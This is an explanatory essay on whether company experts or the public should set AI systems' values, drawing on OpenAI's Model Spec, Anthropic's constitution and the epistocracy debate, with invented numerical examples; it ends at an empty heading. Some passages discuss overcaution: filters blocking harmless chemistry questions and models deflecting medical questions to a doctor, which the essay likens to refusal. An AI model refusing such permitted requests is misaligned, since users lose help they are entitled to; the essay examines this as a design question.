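# Public bias and expert bias in deciding the values of AI systems

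## Who sets the values of AI systems now, and what the dispute is about

The values of an AI system are the priorities that guide its behaviour when the facts and the user's instructions leave more than one response open. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about politics, health, money and family quarrels. They also send e-mails, book travel and pay bills for users. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the system should give an opinion or only report the opinions of others, whether it should help with a dangerous project, and whether it should carry out an order that the user may regret. These decisions set the system's values for a great many users at once, and employees of the companies that build the systems currently make them.

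Making models more capable does not remove the need to choose their values. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively. But what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgements, so intelligence alone is not enough to settle which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the company adds, the model would make every decision about when to refuse, and people would have no way to debate those decisions.

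### Who writes the documents and who can change them

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a behaviour document, a statement of how the company's AI model should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first released in 2024. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this version replaced one that was only about ten weeks old.

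In March 2026 OpenAI described how its staff write the text. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed wording, and many more from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications give input. A broad group from several of these departments approves the final updates. OpenAI reports that staff often reach real consensus once they have written a trade-off down precisely, but it does not explain there who decides when they still disagree. Outsiders can send criticism but cannot approve changes. The company credits many changes to public feedback, some of it gathered through organised public input exercises.

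Staff also weigh their company's own interests. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists three goals: to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm so that it keeps its "license to operate".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks reviewers from outside the company. Askell wrote most of the text. Carlsmith, according to the document, wrote significant parts of many sections and had a central role in revising it. The document is about 20,000 words long, according to the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), which introduces Askell as Anthropic's head of personality alignment.

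OpenAI's text consists mostly of ranked rules of action, while Anthropic's puts more weight on character and judgement. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic stresses that it explains its intentions, and the reasons for them, to the model.

Anthropic expects to change the constitution in important ways and concedes that parts of its thinking may come to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". How it should make such changes is disputed. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi asks Anthropic to commit to always consulting at least Askell and the newest Claude Opus model, and to announcing publicly if it overrides either of them. Even this commitment would not guarantee a say to anyone outside the company.

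Developers and users do have some control, within limits that the company draws. The division of labour, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, is that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the model's work inside both. OpenAI puts this into practice by giving each rule and each instruction a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the higher one:

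- Hard rules bind everybody. No developer or user can switch them off, and most of them are prohibitions, for instance on conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe or to direct physical harm.
- Defaults at the user level, such as truthfulness and objectivity, hold until somebody explicitly asks for something else.
- Guidelines, such as those on tone, are weaker still, and the model may depart from them because the context suggests it.

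Moving a principle to a different level can matter as much as rewording it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compares the October 2026 text with the previous version and finds that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the top level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the move, though he also reports a Claude model's view that it changes little in practice. Users set many of the values that govern their own conversations, but OpenAI decides which values they may change and sets the defaults for those who change nothing.

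### What the companies have to decide

Political questions are a plain example. OpenAI's staff imagined a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat and later asks about a US Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. thezvi reports that under the October 2026 Spec, the model should describe how supporters and critics see the ruling, without quietly leaning towards the user's party. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the model may take a partisan angle if the user explicitly asks for one. For a question about the morality of abortion, a designer could similarly have the model set out the case on each side, argue for one of them, or decline to discuss it. Balance is itself a choice, because a person who thinks one side defends a grave wrong will not regard an even-handed summary as neutral.

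OpenAI also decides how its models should handle risky requests. If a user asks for help making a bomb, OpenAI wants the model to put its hard safety boundaries ahead of the request. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first insists on an ethical justification. Because tobacco also kills people, treating the two requests differently gives weight to the law, to how directly the harm follows, and to the freedom of adults to run a lawful business without a lecture. A public-health specialist or a tobacco farmer might draw the line somewhere else.

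Another question is when a model should follow a user and when it should warn them. Under OpenAI's current approach, a model may point out that the user could regret an angry e-mail and may help them think it over, but it must not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have made. The same idea applies when a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If that user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and place the order if they confirm. Clubic notes that cupcakes for a child's class should prompt no question. thezvi accepts the rule as a valid option but would let people bind themselves more tightly, so that an earlier instruction at least makes the later one hard to carry out. Both he and OpenAI want to respect the user, but they disagree about whether the user's considered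 wish or their more recent one deserves more respect.

Obedience can also conflict with honesty. In another of OpenAI's examples, which Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but the model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

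### Choosing values and training them in

Writing any of this down does not make a model follow it. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that the text describes the behaviour the company wants and leaves open how engineers produce it. Giving a system its values is an engineering problem, separate from deciding what those values should be.

In supervised learning, engineers adjust a model to imitate examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a person or another model scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. Anthropic uses its constitution in both, as Rozenshtein and colleagues discuss with Askell. It also has Claude write practice material. In Briefly's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell*, Askell describes asking the model to invent situations where the constitution might matter and to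 think through what it would recommend in them.

AI companies have long relied on human ratings as well. A rater sees two answers to a question and marks the better one, and engineers use many thousands of these ratings to adjust the model. Raters usually follow instructions from the company. When the instructions don't cover a case, raters use their own taste, so they make a small part of the choice of values during training.

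Training also does not make models follow the Spec fully. In its own tests, using scenarios built from the Spec, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. It ran these tests before it rewrote the Spec in October, and it warns that the older models score slightly worse partly because it judged them by newer rules. OpenAI gives several reasons for the failures: training lags behind revisions of the Spec, it sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. Current models do not yet fully reflect the October version either, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

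The dispute between experts and publics is about choosing the values of AI systems, which is a separate problem from training the systems to follow them. If every adult on earth voted on the text of the Model Spec, engineers would still find it just as hard to get a model to follow it, and a perfect training method would instil bad values as faithfully as good ones.

### The terms of the dispute

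In expert value-setting, company staff, researchers or other specialists decide how an AI system should behave. In public value-setting, the people whom the system affects decide through votes, surveys or assemblies. Both companies currently use expert value-setting in this broad sense, with some consultation. The choice between expert and public value-setting resembles an older debate in political philosophy about epistocracy, a political system that gives more power to people who know more about politics, for example through extra votes for citizens who pass a test.

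Much of the argument depends on what kind of mistakes a group makes. Suppose 10,000 people guess the weight of an ox, and each guess typically misses by 100 kilograms, some too high and some too low. These are random errors. If the guesses are independent, their average will typically miss by only about 1 kilogram, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, and the square root of 10,000 is 100. Now suppose the ox is standing next to a very large barn, which lowers everyone's guess by 50 kilograms. The average will miss by about 50 kilograms, and a million more guesses will not improve it. An error that shifts the whole group's judgments in the same direction is called systematic bias, and averaging many opinions does not remove it. Experts can share a systematic bias as easily as crowds can.

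Calling a belief biased requires a benchmark, the standard against which the belief counts as mistaken. For a guess at the ox's weight, the benchmark is a pair of scales. For a belief about the economy, it may be an official statistic or the view on which economists agree. A benchmark is harder to find for the values of an AI system, and OpenAI writes that models often work where there is no single moral answer that everyone accepts. Many of the choices are mixed questions, which depend both on facts and on what matters morally. For example, whether a model should explain a hazardous chemical procedure depends partly on how much the explanation would help an attacker and partly on how much a curious student's freedom to learn should count. Specialists can study the first question, but measurement can't answer the second.

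The dispute has reached the general press. Sibarium's *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (2026) introduced readers of the conservative Washington Free Beacon to the ethicists who shape Claude.

The demographic objection to letting experts set the values of AI systems is that the experts are an unrepresentative group whose background and interests skew their judgement. Defenders of the experts reply that democratic publics have biases too, and that these also lean in one direction. Supporters of public control answer that people may have a claim to a say over systems that affect them even if they sometimes judge badly. The philosopher Jason Brennan made the defenders' reply about voters and governments, and the question is whether it also holds for choices about how AI systems behave.

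## The objection that AI experts are an unrepresentative group

The demographic objection began as an answer to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted everyone to have at least one vote and people with more education to have several. He thought the extra votes would stop the largest and least educated class from passing laws in its own favour without persuading anybody else. He also thought that political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund treats Mill's plan as the most serious form of epistocracy and argues against it. He repeated the argument in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008), which later critics usually cite.

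Estlund grants Mill that a well-educated population will tend to rule itself more wisely than one without a good education, other things being equal. Useful education might include basic literacy, some history and economics, and a knowledge of how government works. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that everybody votes in good faith. But he denies that the educated part of a population must therefore rule more wisely than the whole. The educated may "disproportionately have epistemically damaging features", meaning traits that make their judgement worse, and these may cancel the benefit of their education. For example, the people who seek an education might happen to be more racist than their neighbours, and remain so after they graduate. Each of them would vote more wisely than they would have done without a degree, but as a group they might still vote no better than anyone else.

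The state could balance the group by giving extra votes only to a set of graduates who match the population in race, class and gender. If a critic points to religion or sexual orientation, the state can correct for those too. Estlund replies that some traits, such as racism, are very hard to measure, and that there may be others that nobody has thought of. For example, highly educated people may, for some complicated reason, be more sexually frustrated than other people and therefore govern like puritans.

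He does not claim that graduates actually have such traits. He relies on a principle, familiar from John Rawls, that people who hold power must be able to justify it on grounds that no reasonable person could reject. Given the history of groups that have claimed a right to rule, he thinks it is reasonable to suspect graduates of a hidden bias, and under this principle that suspicion is enough to defeat the case for giving them extra votes. The objection is easy to raise because it requires so little proof, but this also makes it easy to doubt.

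Thomas Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), calls the objection highly speculative. Literate people may be whiter and richer than the population, he writes, but it does not follow that they vote worse. He suggests that Louisiana's university professors, however alike they were, might have passed more just laws than the segregationist politicians whom the state's voters kept electing. But he also notes that officials in that period used sham literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, which weakens the example because the electorate he blames was not fully democratic. He is still right that a group can be unrepresentative and judge better than the population it comes from.

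### Unfair or inaccurate

*Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (Brennan, 2018) separates two complaints that critics call the demographic objection. The first is that giving some demographic groups more power than others is unfair, however good the resulting decisions. The second is that epistocracy will produce bad results, helping people who are already advantaged and harming those who are not. Brennan rejects both, in part because he thinks voters seldom vote out of self-interest.

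*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems and describes expert value-setting as an "epistocratic" approach. If imposing values on people is wrong, it is wrong regardless of its consequences, but whether expert control deepens inequality or fails the public good depends on what the experts decide.

The two complaints need different remedies. If a small team of engineers always chose the best possible behaviour for a chatbot, nobody could call the team inaccurate, but a nurse who used the chatbot every day could still object that she had no say. If the company then hired until its staff mirrored the world's population by race, sex and class, that would partly answer the complaint about unfairness between groups, but the nurse would still have no say. The staff might also share a trait that nobody had measured, so the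 worry about accuracy would remain.

The worry about accuracy applies even if experts act in good faith. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick (2019) note in their summary of the objection that the bias may be unintentional. Estlund explains that self-interest can also bias a group whose members are no more selfish than other people. If only the rich get an education, the ordinary selfishness of educated voters favours the rich, whereas the selfish votes of a random sample of the population would favour no particular set of interests.

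### The gap between knowing more and judging better

Sean Ingham and David Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), set the fairness complaint aside and put the accuracy complaint on firmer ground. They ask epistocrats, the advocates of epistocracy, to name a definite test for the right to vote, such as an exam or a university degree. They call whatever the test measures "measurable competence" and assume that it makes people more likely to vote correctly, that is, for the option that is best by the epistocrat's own standard. Epistocrats never explicitly argue that voters who pass such a test would choose better than the electorate at large, so Ingham and Wiens reconstruct the reasoning for them:

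1. Measurable competence raises a person's chance of voting correctly.
2. So competent citizens are more likely to vote correctly than incompetent ones.
3. An electorate chosen by the test has a larger share of competent voters than an electorate with universal suffrage.
4. So the average voter chosen by the test is more likely to vote correctly than the average voter under universal suffrage.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 3 is almost trivial. The mistake is in moving from step 1 to step 2. Step 1 compares a person with how she would have been had she known less, while step 2 compares two groups of different people, who may differ in many ways besides what they know.

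Ingham and Wiens point out that causation does not imply correlation, and they use statins as an example. Statins lower the risk of heart disease on average, but people who take them may still be at higher risk than people who don't, because their high risk led them to take the drug.

This objection concerns selection bias, where whatever makes people knowledgeable also gives them traits that worsen their judgement. Ingham and Wiens look for its causes in people's opportunities and motives to become competent.

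To show how opportunities matter, Ingham and Wiens imagine a country where a history of racial oppression has left the dominant racial group with better access to university. Party A is the right choice at the next election, and Party B has a record of tolerating or encouraging racial division. Critics of epistocracy usually add that graduates come mostly from the dominant group and that some of them are prejudiced and like what Party B offers. Ingham and Wiens add two versions in which the graduates are not prejudiced. In one, members of the minority distrust Party B because of its past and would vote against it whichever party was better this time. In the other, more members of the minority work in unionised jobs, where they pick up a loyalty to Party A. In both versions, graduates are less likely to vote correctly only because people without degrees happen to lean towards the right option.

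Even where everyone has equal schooling, people's motives can make the well-informed an unrepresentative group. A single vote almost never decides an election, so studying the candidates brings little practical reward. Some people do it anyway because they enjoy collecting facts that support what they already believe, or because they want to win arguments. Others are open-minded but see no reason to study the candidates. If most citizens belong to one of these two groups, the people who pass an exam on the candidates' policies will mostly be partisans.

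To tell whether informed voters choose better, researchers would need to know how all these traits are distributed in the population and how strongly each affects votes. They cannot settle the matter by checking the results, because people disagree about which option was correct. Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect the average voter in an epistocracy to choose better than the average voter in a democracy. They do not claim that the epistocratic voter would choose worse, and they acknowledge that their argument gives no reason to endorse universal suffrage. They still think the argument is enough to end practical discussion of epistocracy, because better decisions were all that epistocracy had to offer.

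### A worked example

The following figures are invented. In some country, a person who knows little about politics has a 60% chance of judging a public question correctly. Being informed raises that chance by 10 percentage points. A trait common in affluent circles, such as assuming that everybody has savings to fall back on, lowers it by 25 points. Affluent people also find it easier to become informed, so 70% of informed people have the trait, compared with 20% of the rest.

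| | Chance of judging correctly without the trait | Chance with the trait | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 70% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Not informed | 60% | 35% | 55% |

The average for the informed is 60 + 10 − (0.70 × 25) = 52.5. For everybody else it is 60 − (0.20 × 25) = 55. Knowledge adds 10 points whether or not a person has the trait, but the informed do worse as a group because far more of them have it. If this country gave all its votes to the informed, decisions would be made by the group with slightly worse judgment, even though being informed improves the judgment of each person in it.

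Small changes to the figures reverse the result. The informed do worse only if the harm done by the trait, multiplied by the difference in its frequency between the two groups, exceeds the benefit of knowledge. Here that product is 25 × 0.5, or 12.5 points, and the benefit is 10. If the trait subtracted 20 points, the groups would tie at 56%. If it subtracted 15, the informed would lead by 59.5% to 57%. Someone with good grounds for thinking that knowledge helps a lot and the trait does little harm would have a reason to prefer the informed. Ingham and Wiens think that nobody has such grounds in politics, where many traits could affect a vote.

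They accept that people have such grounds in engineering. Engineering knowledge is not spread randomly through the population, but a person's race or class may not affect which of two bridge designs they think is better. If some engineers stand to profit from one design, the panel can make them declare that interest or leave them out.

### The routes into an AI company

Ingham and Wiens wrote about voters, so applying their categories to AI companies is an extrapolation. The suspicions it produces are plausible guesses that would need to be tested against data about the staff. For purely technical matters, the bridge is the better comparison. Engineers can measure whether a new filter blocks more requests for bomb-making instructions, and their upbringing should make little difference to the answer. But their upbringing and outlook may matter a good deal when they decide how many harmless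 questions from chemistry students the filter is allowed to block.

Step 1 is also less clearly true for such a decision. Ingham and Wiens let the epistocrat assume that the tested knowledge improves judgement. Skill in training language models helps a person predict what a model will do, which is useful for the factual part of a mixed question. But it is hard to see how it would help anyone weigh a student's freedom to learn against a small risk of an attack. An ethicist's training might help more, but people can reasonably disagree about who counts as wise, which Landa and Pevnick list as a second standard objection to epistocracy. In the worked example, the 10 points for knowledge may shrink towards zero while the trait does as much harm as before. With no benefit from knowledge, the staff would judge worse than the public if the trait were even slightly more common among them.

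How people become AI experts could shape their moral judgement as well as their skills. If a company recruits mainly from selective universities and expects its staff to live in an expensive city, people who grew up with money are more likely to get in. Their upbringing also affects what they regard as normal. Someone who has always had a doctor to ring may think the careful way for a model to answer medical questions is to tell the user to see one, but for a user who has no doctor, that answer is close to a refusal.

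Beliefs about AI also affect who applies for jobs in AI. Someone who expects AI to do enormous good has a reason to join the field, and so does someone who fears it and wants to make it safer. People who think nobody should build it mostly stay away. Enthusiasts and worriers disagree about a lot, but both think AI matters enormously. That belief could affect how much everyday usefulness they would give up to avoid a remote catastrophe, or how far they would let a model act on its own. They may be right about these things, but the fact that hiring selects for their views is not evidence that they are.

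The work itself can change people. Mulligan explains Estlund's objection with a voter who distrusts a presidential candidate because the candidate knows a lot about international finance. The voter may think Wall Street jobs make people indifferent to social justice, or attract people who already are. Both could happen in an AI company. An employee who spends years dealing with complaints about over-cautious answers may come to see every refusal as a fault, and one who owns shares gains when more people use the product. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a critical survey of how developers set the values of language models, quotes a warning that commercial incentives may end up determining those values if nobody sets up a process that includes humanity. More varied hiring would do little about this kind of influence, because every new recruit would be exposed to it.

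Outsiders may also be right for reasons unrelated to expertise. For example, people whose welfare payments stopped because of a computer error may want a model to ask for permission before every step it takes on their behalf. If models are in fact unreliable at long tasks, these people will have picked the better default, even if they know nothing about how models work. An engineer could choose differently because he never had such an experience, without being selfish or prejudiced.

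Epistocrats sometimes answer that ordinary people can choose the goals while the well-informed choose the means. M. P. Méndez doubts that this solves the problem. Because inequalities persist, the well-informed would share a similar social and economic background, would probably reproduce their group's implicit biases, and would not know how lay people want policies carried out. Much of a behaviour document is about how to carry out goals. Nearly everyone wants a model to be considerate, but people differ over whether a considerate model should warn them about an angry e-mail or simply send it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) calls for gathering values from more groups and cultures than the developers' own.

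### Whether a finer test would help

One natural reply is to test for more than knowledge. Adam Gibbons (2022) considers whether better selection methods could avoid giving power to people who are informed but irrational. An AI company could ask applicants to make the best case for a view they reject, check whether they change their minds when the evidence changes, and keep people with a financial stake out of certain decisions. Ingham and Wiens themselves support excluding people with conflicts of interest.

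Their argument still applies to whatever test remains. Any real test measures something observable, and one can always ask why some people pass it and others do not. Ambitious applicants may learn what the examiners want to hear, and the examiners may prefer candidates who reason as they do. An epistocrat could avoid the question by defining competence as whatever makes people judge correctly, but that would make step 2 true by definition, and nobody would know how to test for competence.

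Gibbons also suggests using only epistocratic institutions that already have a good record. This is a better answer, because a good record is direct evidence of good results and makes it matter less who decides. An AI company's record could show whether its models gave dangerous help or false information, but it would be harder to tell from the record whether the company had struck the right balance on contested moral questions, since the two sides would first have to agree on a benchmark.

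Responsibility might improve judgement too. Landa and Pevnick argue that elected officials have stronger incentives than ordinary citizens to become competent, because their decisions make more difference and voters hold them to account. Ingham and Wiens accept that this could work, provided that the people elected were already at least as likely as ordinary citizens to support good policies. The staff who write behaviour documents also make decisions that matter, but they answer to an employer rather than to voters, and nobody has shown that they were at least as likely as ordinary citizens to support good policies before they took the job.

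Brennan's "Government by Simulated Oracle" would replace the test with statistics. Officials would survey what citizens want, who they are and how much they know, then calculate what the same population would want if everyone answered every knowledge question correctly. This estimate is called the public's enlightened preferences, and a company could produce one for its users. It is reliable only if the survey records every trait that affects both knowledge and opinion. If the survey in the invented country left out the assumption about savings and asked nothing else that would reveal it, statisticians would mistake the effect of that assumption for an effect of knowledge. Their simulated public would then judge correctly 52.5% of the time, as the informed do, which is less often than the real public does.

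Claudio López-Guerra's "enfranchisement lottery" can avoid this problem. It draws a random sample of citizens, invites them to a course that builds their competence, and lets everyone who takes part vote. If everybody in a large sample takes the course, Ingham and Wiens find no selection bias, because the voters differ from the population only in what they have learnt. Suppose that three in ten people in the invented country are informed at the start. Then 35% of the whole population have the harmful trait, and a random sample in which everyone ends up informed would judge correctly 61.25% of the time, more often than either of the original groups. Brennan's version adds an exam and takes the vote away from anyone who fails. Ingham and Wiens object that this reintroduces the bias, since partisans may study harder and the organisers' leanings may influence the briefing materials and the exam.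 An AI company that wanted the benefit of the lottery would have to teach a random group of the people its models affect and then let all of them decide, including those its staff would never have hired.

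## Brennan's reply that democracy fails the same test

Jason Brennan accepts that most forms of epistocracy would give more power to people who are already advantaged. Surveys of basic political knowledge routinely find that white people know more on average than Black people, the rich more than the poor, the employed more than the unemployed, and men more than women. If voters had to pass a test, the electorate would be whiter, richer and more male than the population. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), which summarises his 2018 paper, Brennan replies that the electorates of real democracies do not match their populations either.

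According to Brennan, members of ethnic majorities, people on higher incomes, men, the employed and the middle-aged generally vote at higher rates than others, even where voting is compulsory. (American women, however, have voted at higher rates than men in every presidential election since 1980.) A rich white Australian and a poor Black one have equal power in law, but he argues that rich white people have more influence in practice. Anyone who thinks an unrepresentative electorate is unjust in itself must therefore condemn existing democracies too. Brennan wants critics to compare how unrepresentative each system is, instead of rejecting epistocracy and assuming that democracy has no such problem.

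Brennan also argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed* that a concern for fair procedures does not lead to universal equal suffrage. Drawing decision-makers by lot, for example, gives everyone the same chance of power but leaves most people without a vote.

A defender of democracy can answer that citizens who don't vote still have the right to. If more poor people voted next time, they would narrow the gap without having to pass an exam. This is a good answer to the complaint that epistocracy shuts people out, but a weaker one to complaints about its results, because politicians can neglect people who never vote even if they have the right to.

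### The ranking of eight systems

Brennan ranks eight systems by how much extra power advantaged people would have under each, from the least to the most:

1. Enlightened-preference voting, his later name for Government by Simulated Oracle. Everybody votes, and officials correct the result for gaps in knowledge.
2. The enfranchisement lottery. A random sample of citizens takes paid training and then votes.
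3. Universal suffrage with compulsory voting.
4. Universal suffrage with voluntary voting.
5. Values-only voting. Citizens choose broad goals and bureaucrats decide how to pursue them.
6. An epistocratic veto. A council of people who have passed a competence test can strike down laws.
7. Plural voting. More competent citizens get extra votes, as Mill proposed.
8. Restricted suffrage. Only people who pass a test can vote.

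Compulsory voting ranks above voluntary voting because it brings more disadvantaged people to the polls. The lottery ranks high because everyone has the same chance of selection, although López-Guerra (2021) acknowledges that it would disenfranchise most citizens at any given election. Brennan's summary does not explain why values-only voting ranks below ordinary elections, but the likely reason is that bureaucrats, who come mostly from advantaged groups, would have more to decide. Kogelmann (2022) explains in *Finding the Epistocrats* that the council with the veto could not make laws, appoint officials or issue regulations. Its members could still protect any existing arrangement that suited them if changing it required a new law.

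Brennan calls the ranking rough and says it holds other things being equal. He bases it on turnout and the design of each system, and the summary includes no measurements of how much power each group would have. In 2018 he claimed some forms of epistocracy escape the objection altogether, but in 2020 he was slightly more cautious and allowed that even the top two are not flawless.

The ranking also does not show which system makes the best decisions. Enlightened-preference voting could be the most representative of the eight and still give worse results than compulsory voting.

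None of the eight gives power to a small professional staff. Critics accused Brennan of wanting the rule of experts. He replied in *Schleisser contra Brennan on Epistocracy, Sort Of* that he was not proposing to make Harvard's economics department a ruling oligarchy. He wants many people to rule, but wants them to be somewhat better informed than the public at large.

### How enlightened-preference voting works

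This is Brennan's favourite proposal. He explained it to the journalist Sean Illing in an interview that Illing (2018), in *Epistocracy*, published, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Everyone votes, even children. They choose a candidate or party, or take a side in a referendum.
2. They give demographic information about themselves, which officials store anonymously.
3. They take a short quiz on basic political knowledge. Brennan (2016) suggests asking which party controls Congress or what the unemployment rate is.
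4. Statisticians estimate how knowledge affects people's choices by comparing people from similar backgrounds who scored differently.
5. They calculate how each person would probably have voted with a perfect score and an unchanged background, and add up the results.

The government would publish the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists could check the calculation.

A hypothetical referendum on a road toll shows what the correction does. In the imagined country, 60% of people live in villages and 40% in the city. A quarter of villagers and three-quarters of city people do well enough on the quiz to count as informed. Among villagers, 40% of the informed and 20% of the rest support the toll. In the city, the figures are 70% and 60%.

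| How officials count the votes | Support for the toll |
|---|---|
| Every vote counts equally | 42% |
| Only informed people vote | 60% |
| Everybody votes, with a correction for knowledge | 52% |

Under ordinary voting the toll fails. If only informed people could vote, it would pass easily, partly because two-thirds of them live in the city. The correction keeps villagers at 60% of the public and estimates how people would vote if everyone were as well informed as the quarter who did well. Support is then (0.60 × 40) + (0.40 × 70), or 52%. Of the 18-point difference between the first two rows, 10 points come from the estimated effect of knowledge and 8 from villagers being underrepresented among informed voters.

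Kogelmann describes a simple version in which people who do well enough on the quiz vote for themselves and for everyone in their demographic group who did not. Each informed villager would then cast four votes, and the toll would again get 52%. This stops working once the survey records age, race, sex, religion and income as well, because some combinations will contain hardly anybody who passed. The blog post *In defense of Brennanian epistocracy* describes the usual solution, which is a linear regression. Statisticians fit one equation to all the answers, so that people in small groups borrow information from people who resemble them in some respects. For the toll, the equation could be:

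Support = 20 + (20 × informed) + (40 × city) − (10 × informed × city)

"Informed" is 1 for a person who did well on the quiz and 0 for anyone else, and "city" is 1 for a city dweller and 0 for a villager. The last term is there because knowledge raises support by 20 points in the villages but only 10 in the city. To simulate an informed public, statisticians set "informed" to 1 for everyone and leave "city" unchanged.

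Brennan points out that political scientists already use this method, and that anyone who wants to know how much demographics influence a real vote needs it too. He is right that it corrects for more than an ordinary election does. But as Ingham and Wiens object, it can't correct for traits that the survey doesn't record. In the toll example, the informed villagers might mostly be commuters who sit in city traffic every morning. Some of the 20 points that the equation credits to knowledge would then come from commuting, so teaching the other villagers the quiz answers would win over fewer of them than the equation predicts.

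### Who writes the knowledge test

In a handbook chapter, Brennan specifies that the simulated public is fully informed "according to some test of basic knowledge". Whoever writes the test therefore decides what the simulated public knows. A quiz about traffic jams and a quiz about rural bus services would probably identify different villagers as informed, so the estimated support for the toll could depend on the quiz.

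Illing asked who would write the test questions and mentioned the literacy tests of the segregated American South. Brennan expects both main American parties to try to manipulate the test. He proposes choosing about 500 citizens at random, paying them well, guaranteeing them time off work and letting them write it together. He thinks people can identify what a voter ought to know even when they lack that knowledge themselves. He says his ten-year-old son could sensibly describe a good spouse but is not ready to choose one.

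The plan would make it harder for a party to capture the test, but the analogy has limits. Most people could say that a voter should understand the economy. To write a fair quiz, the 500 would also have to choose particular facts about the economy and mark some answers as wrong. They would need advisers for this, and the advisers' own leanings could influence the questions. Under the plan, a random group of ordinary people would also decide which facts matter. If they can do that after some weeks of paid discussion, a supporter of public control may reasonably ask why they could not learn the answers too and decide on the toll themselves.

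Kogelmann also argues that a knowledge test would miss some of the faults Brennan objects to in voters. Brennan's original argument for epistocracy compares voters to a jury and holds that people have a right not to be judged by jurors who are ignorant, irrational, impaired, immoral or corrupt. A knowledge test can screen out ignorant voters, and a harder one might catch some faulty reasoning. But people who know all the facts could still vote for racial segregation, or vote to take the property of people who cannot vote. Kogelmann adds that a test cannot show whether people will act on the moral knowledge they have. Enlightened-preference voting has the same limit, because the simulated public has more information but the same prejudices, except any that the information corrects.

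### Turnout, hidden traits and evidence

Brennan's argument about turnout concerns who votes, and it could be right even if uninformed voters judged very well. Adam Gibbons makes a separate argument, which could be right even if everyone voted, that less informed voters may have traits of their own that make their judgement worse. The economist Bryan Caplan looked for evidence that the public does have such traits.

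We can learn little from turnout about which voters judge better. In the invented country from the previous section, the informed judge correctly 52.5% of the time and everybody else 55%. If 80% of the informed vote but only half of the rest do, the informed make up 41% of voters instead of 30%. That is a real difference in power, but it lowers the average voter's chance of judging correctly only from 54.25% to about 54%. The same gap in turnout would raise that chance if the informed were the better judges.

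Brennan separately answers the worry that epistocracy would harm the disadvantaged. He argues that a group benefits from power only if its members support things that serve their interests, and misinformed people often don't. He writes that giving someone a gun does them no good if they use it to shoot themselves in the foot. This argument needs evidence that the group is misinformed about the matter at hand, and that people with more power would look after the group's interests better than the group does itself.

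Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, applies the objection's reasoning to democracy. He argues that any advantage democrats claim for ordinary voters may also come with traits that make their judgement worse. For example, democrats may say that people will choose what is good for them because they care about their own interests, but people who know little about the candidates may not be able to tell which of them would serve those interests. If race, class and gender inevitably bias people, as Estlund wrote, they also bias the people whom an epistocracy would exclude.

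Gibbons makes the same point about whole electorates. Some democrats argue that a large and diverse group can decide well even when its members know little. He replies that the group may also be polarised or ignorant, which could cancel the benefit of its diversity.

Brennan cites psychological evidence suggesting that moderately well-informed people are typically more prone to various biases than less informed people, though the difference disappears on certain issues. He does not claim that less informed people are more biased. The evidence is enough to show that ignorance does not protect people from bias, but it is not a reason to prefer informed people.

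His most uncomfortable example is votes for women. Mill defended them partly because he thought they would lead to better results. Before women could vote, a sceptic could have said that nobody knew what other traits the new voters would bring, and Gibbons concedes that this kind of doubt is hard to rebut decisively. The doubt would not have weakened Mill's argument that excluding women was unjust. Since reasoning only about accuracy would have given people a reason for caution about women's suffrage, they should be wary of using accuracy alone to decide who gets a say.

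Estlund had already accepted, as had Ingham and Wiens, that their objection gives no positive support to equal voting. Gibbons adds that people who claim an institution would decide better if it were more democratic need the same proof as those who argue for epistocracy. Neither side usually has that proof, and he thinks this favours leaving existing institutions alone.

### The worked example with a misconception added

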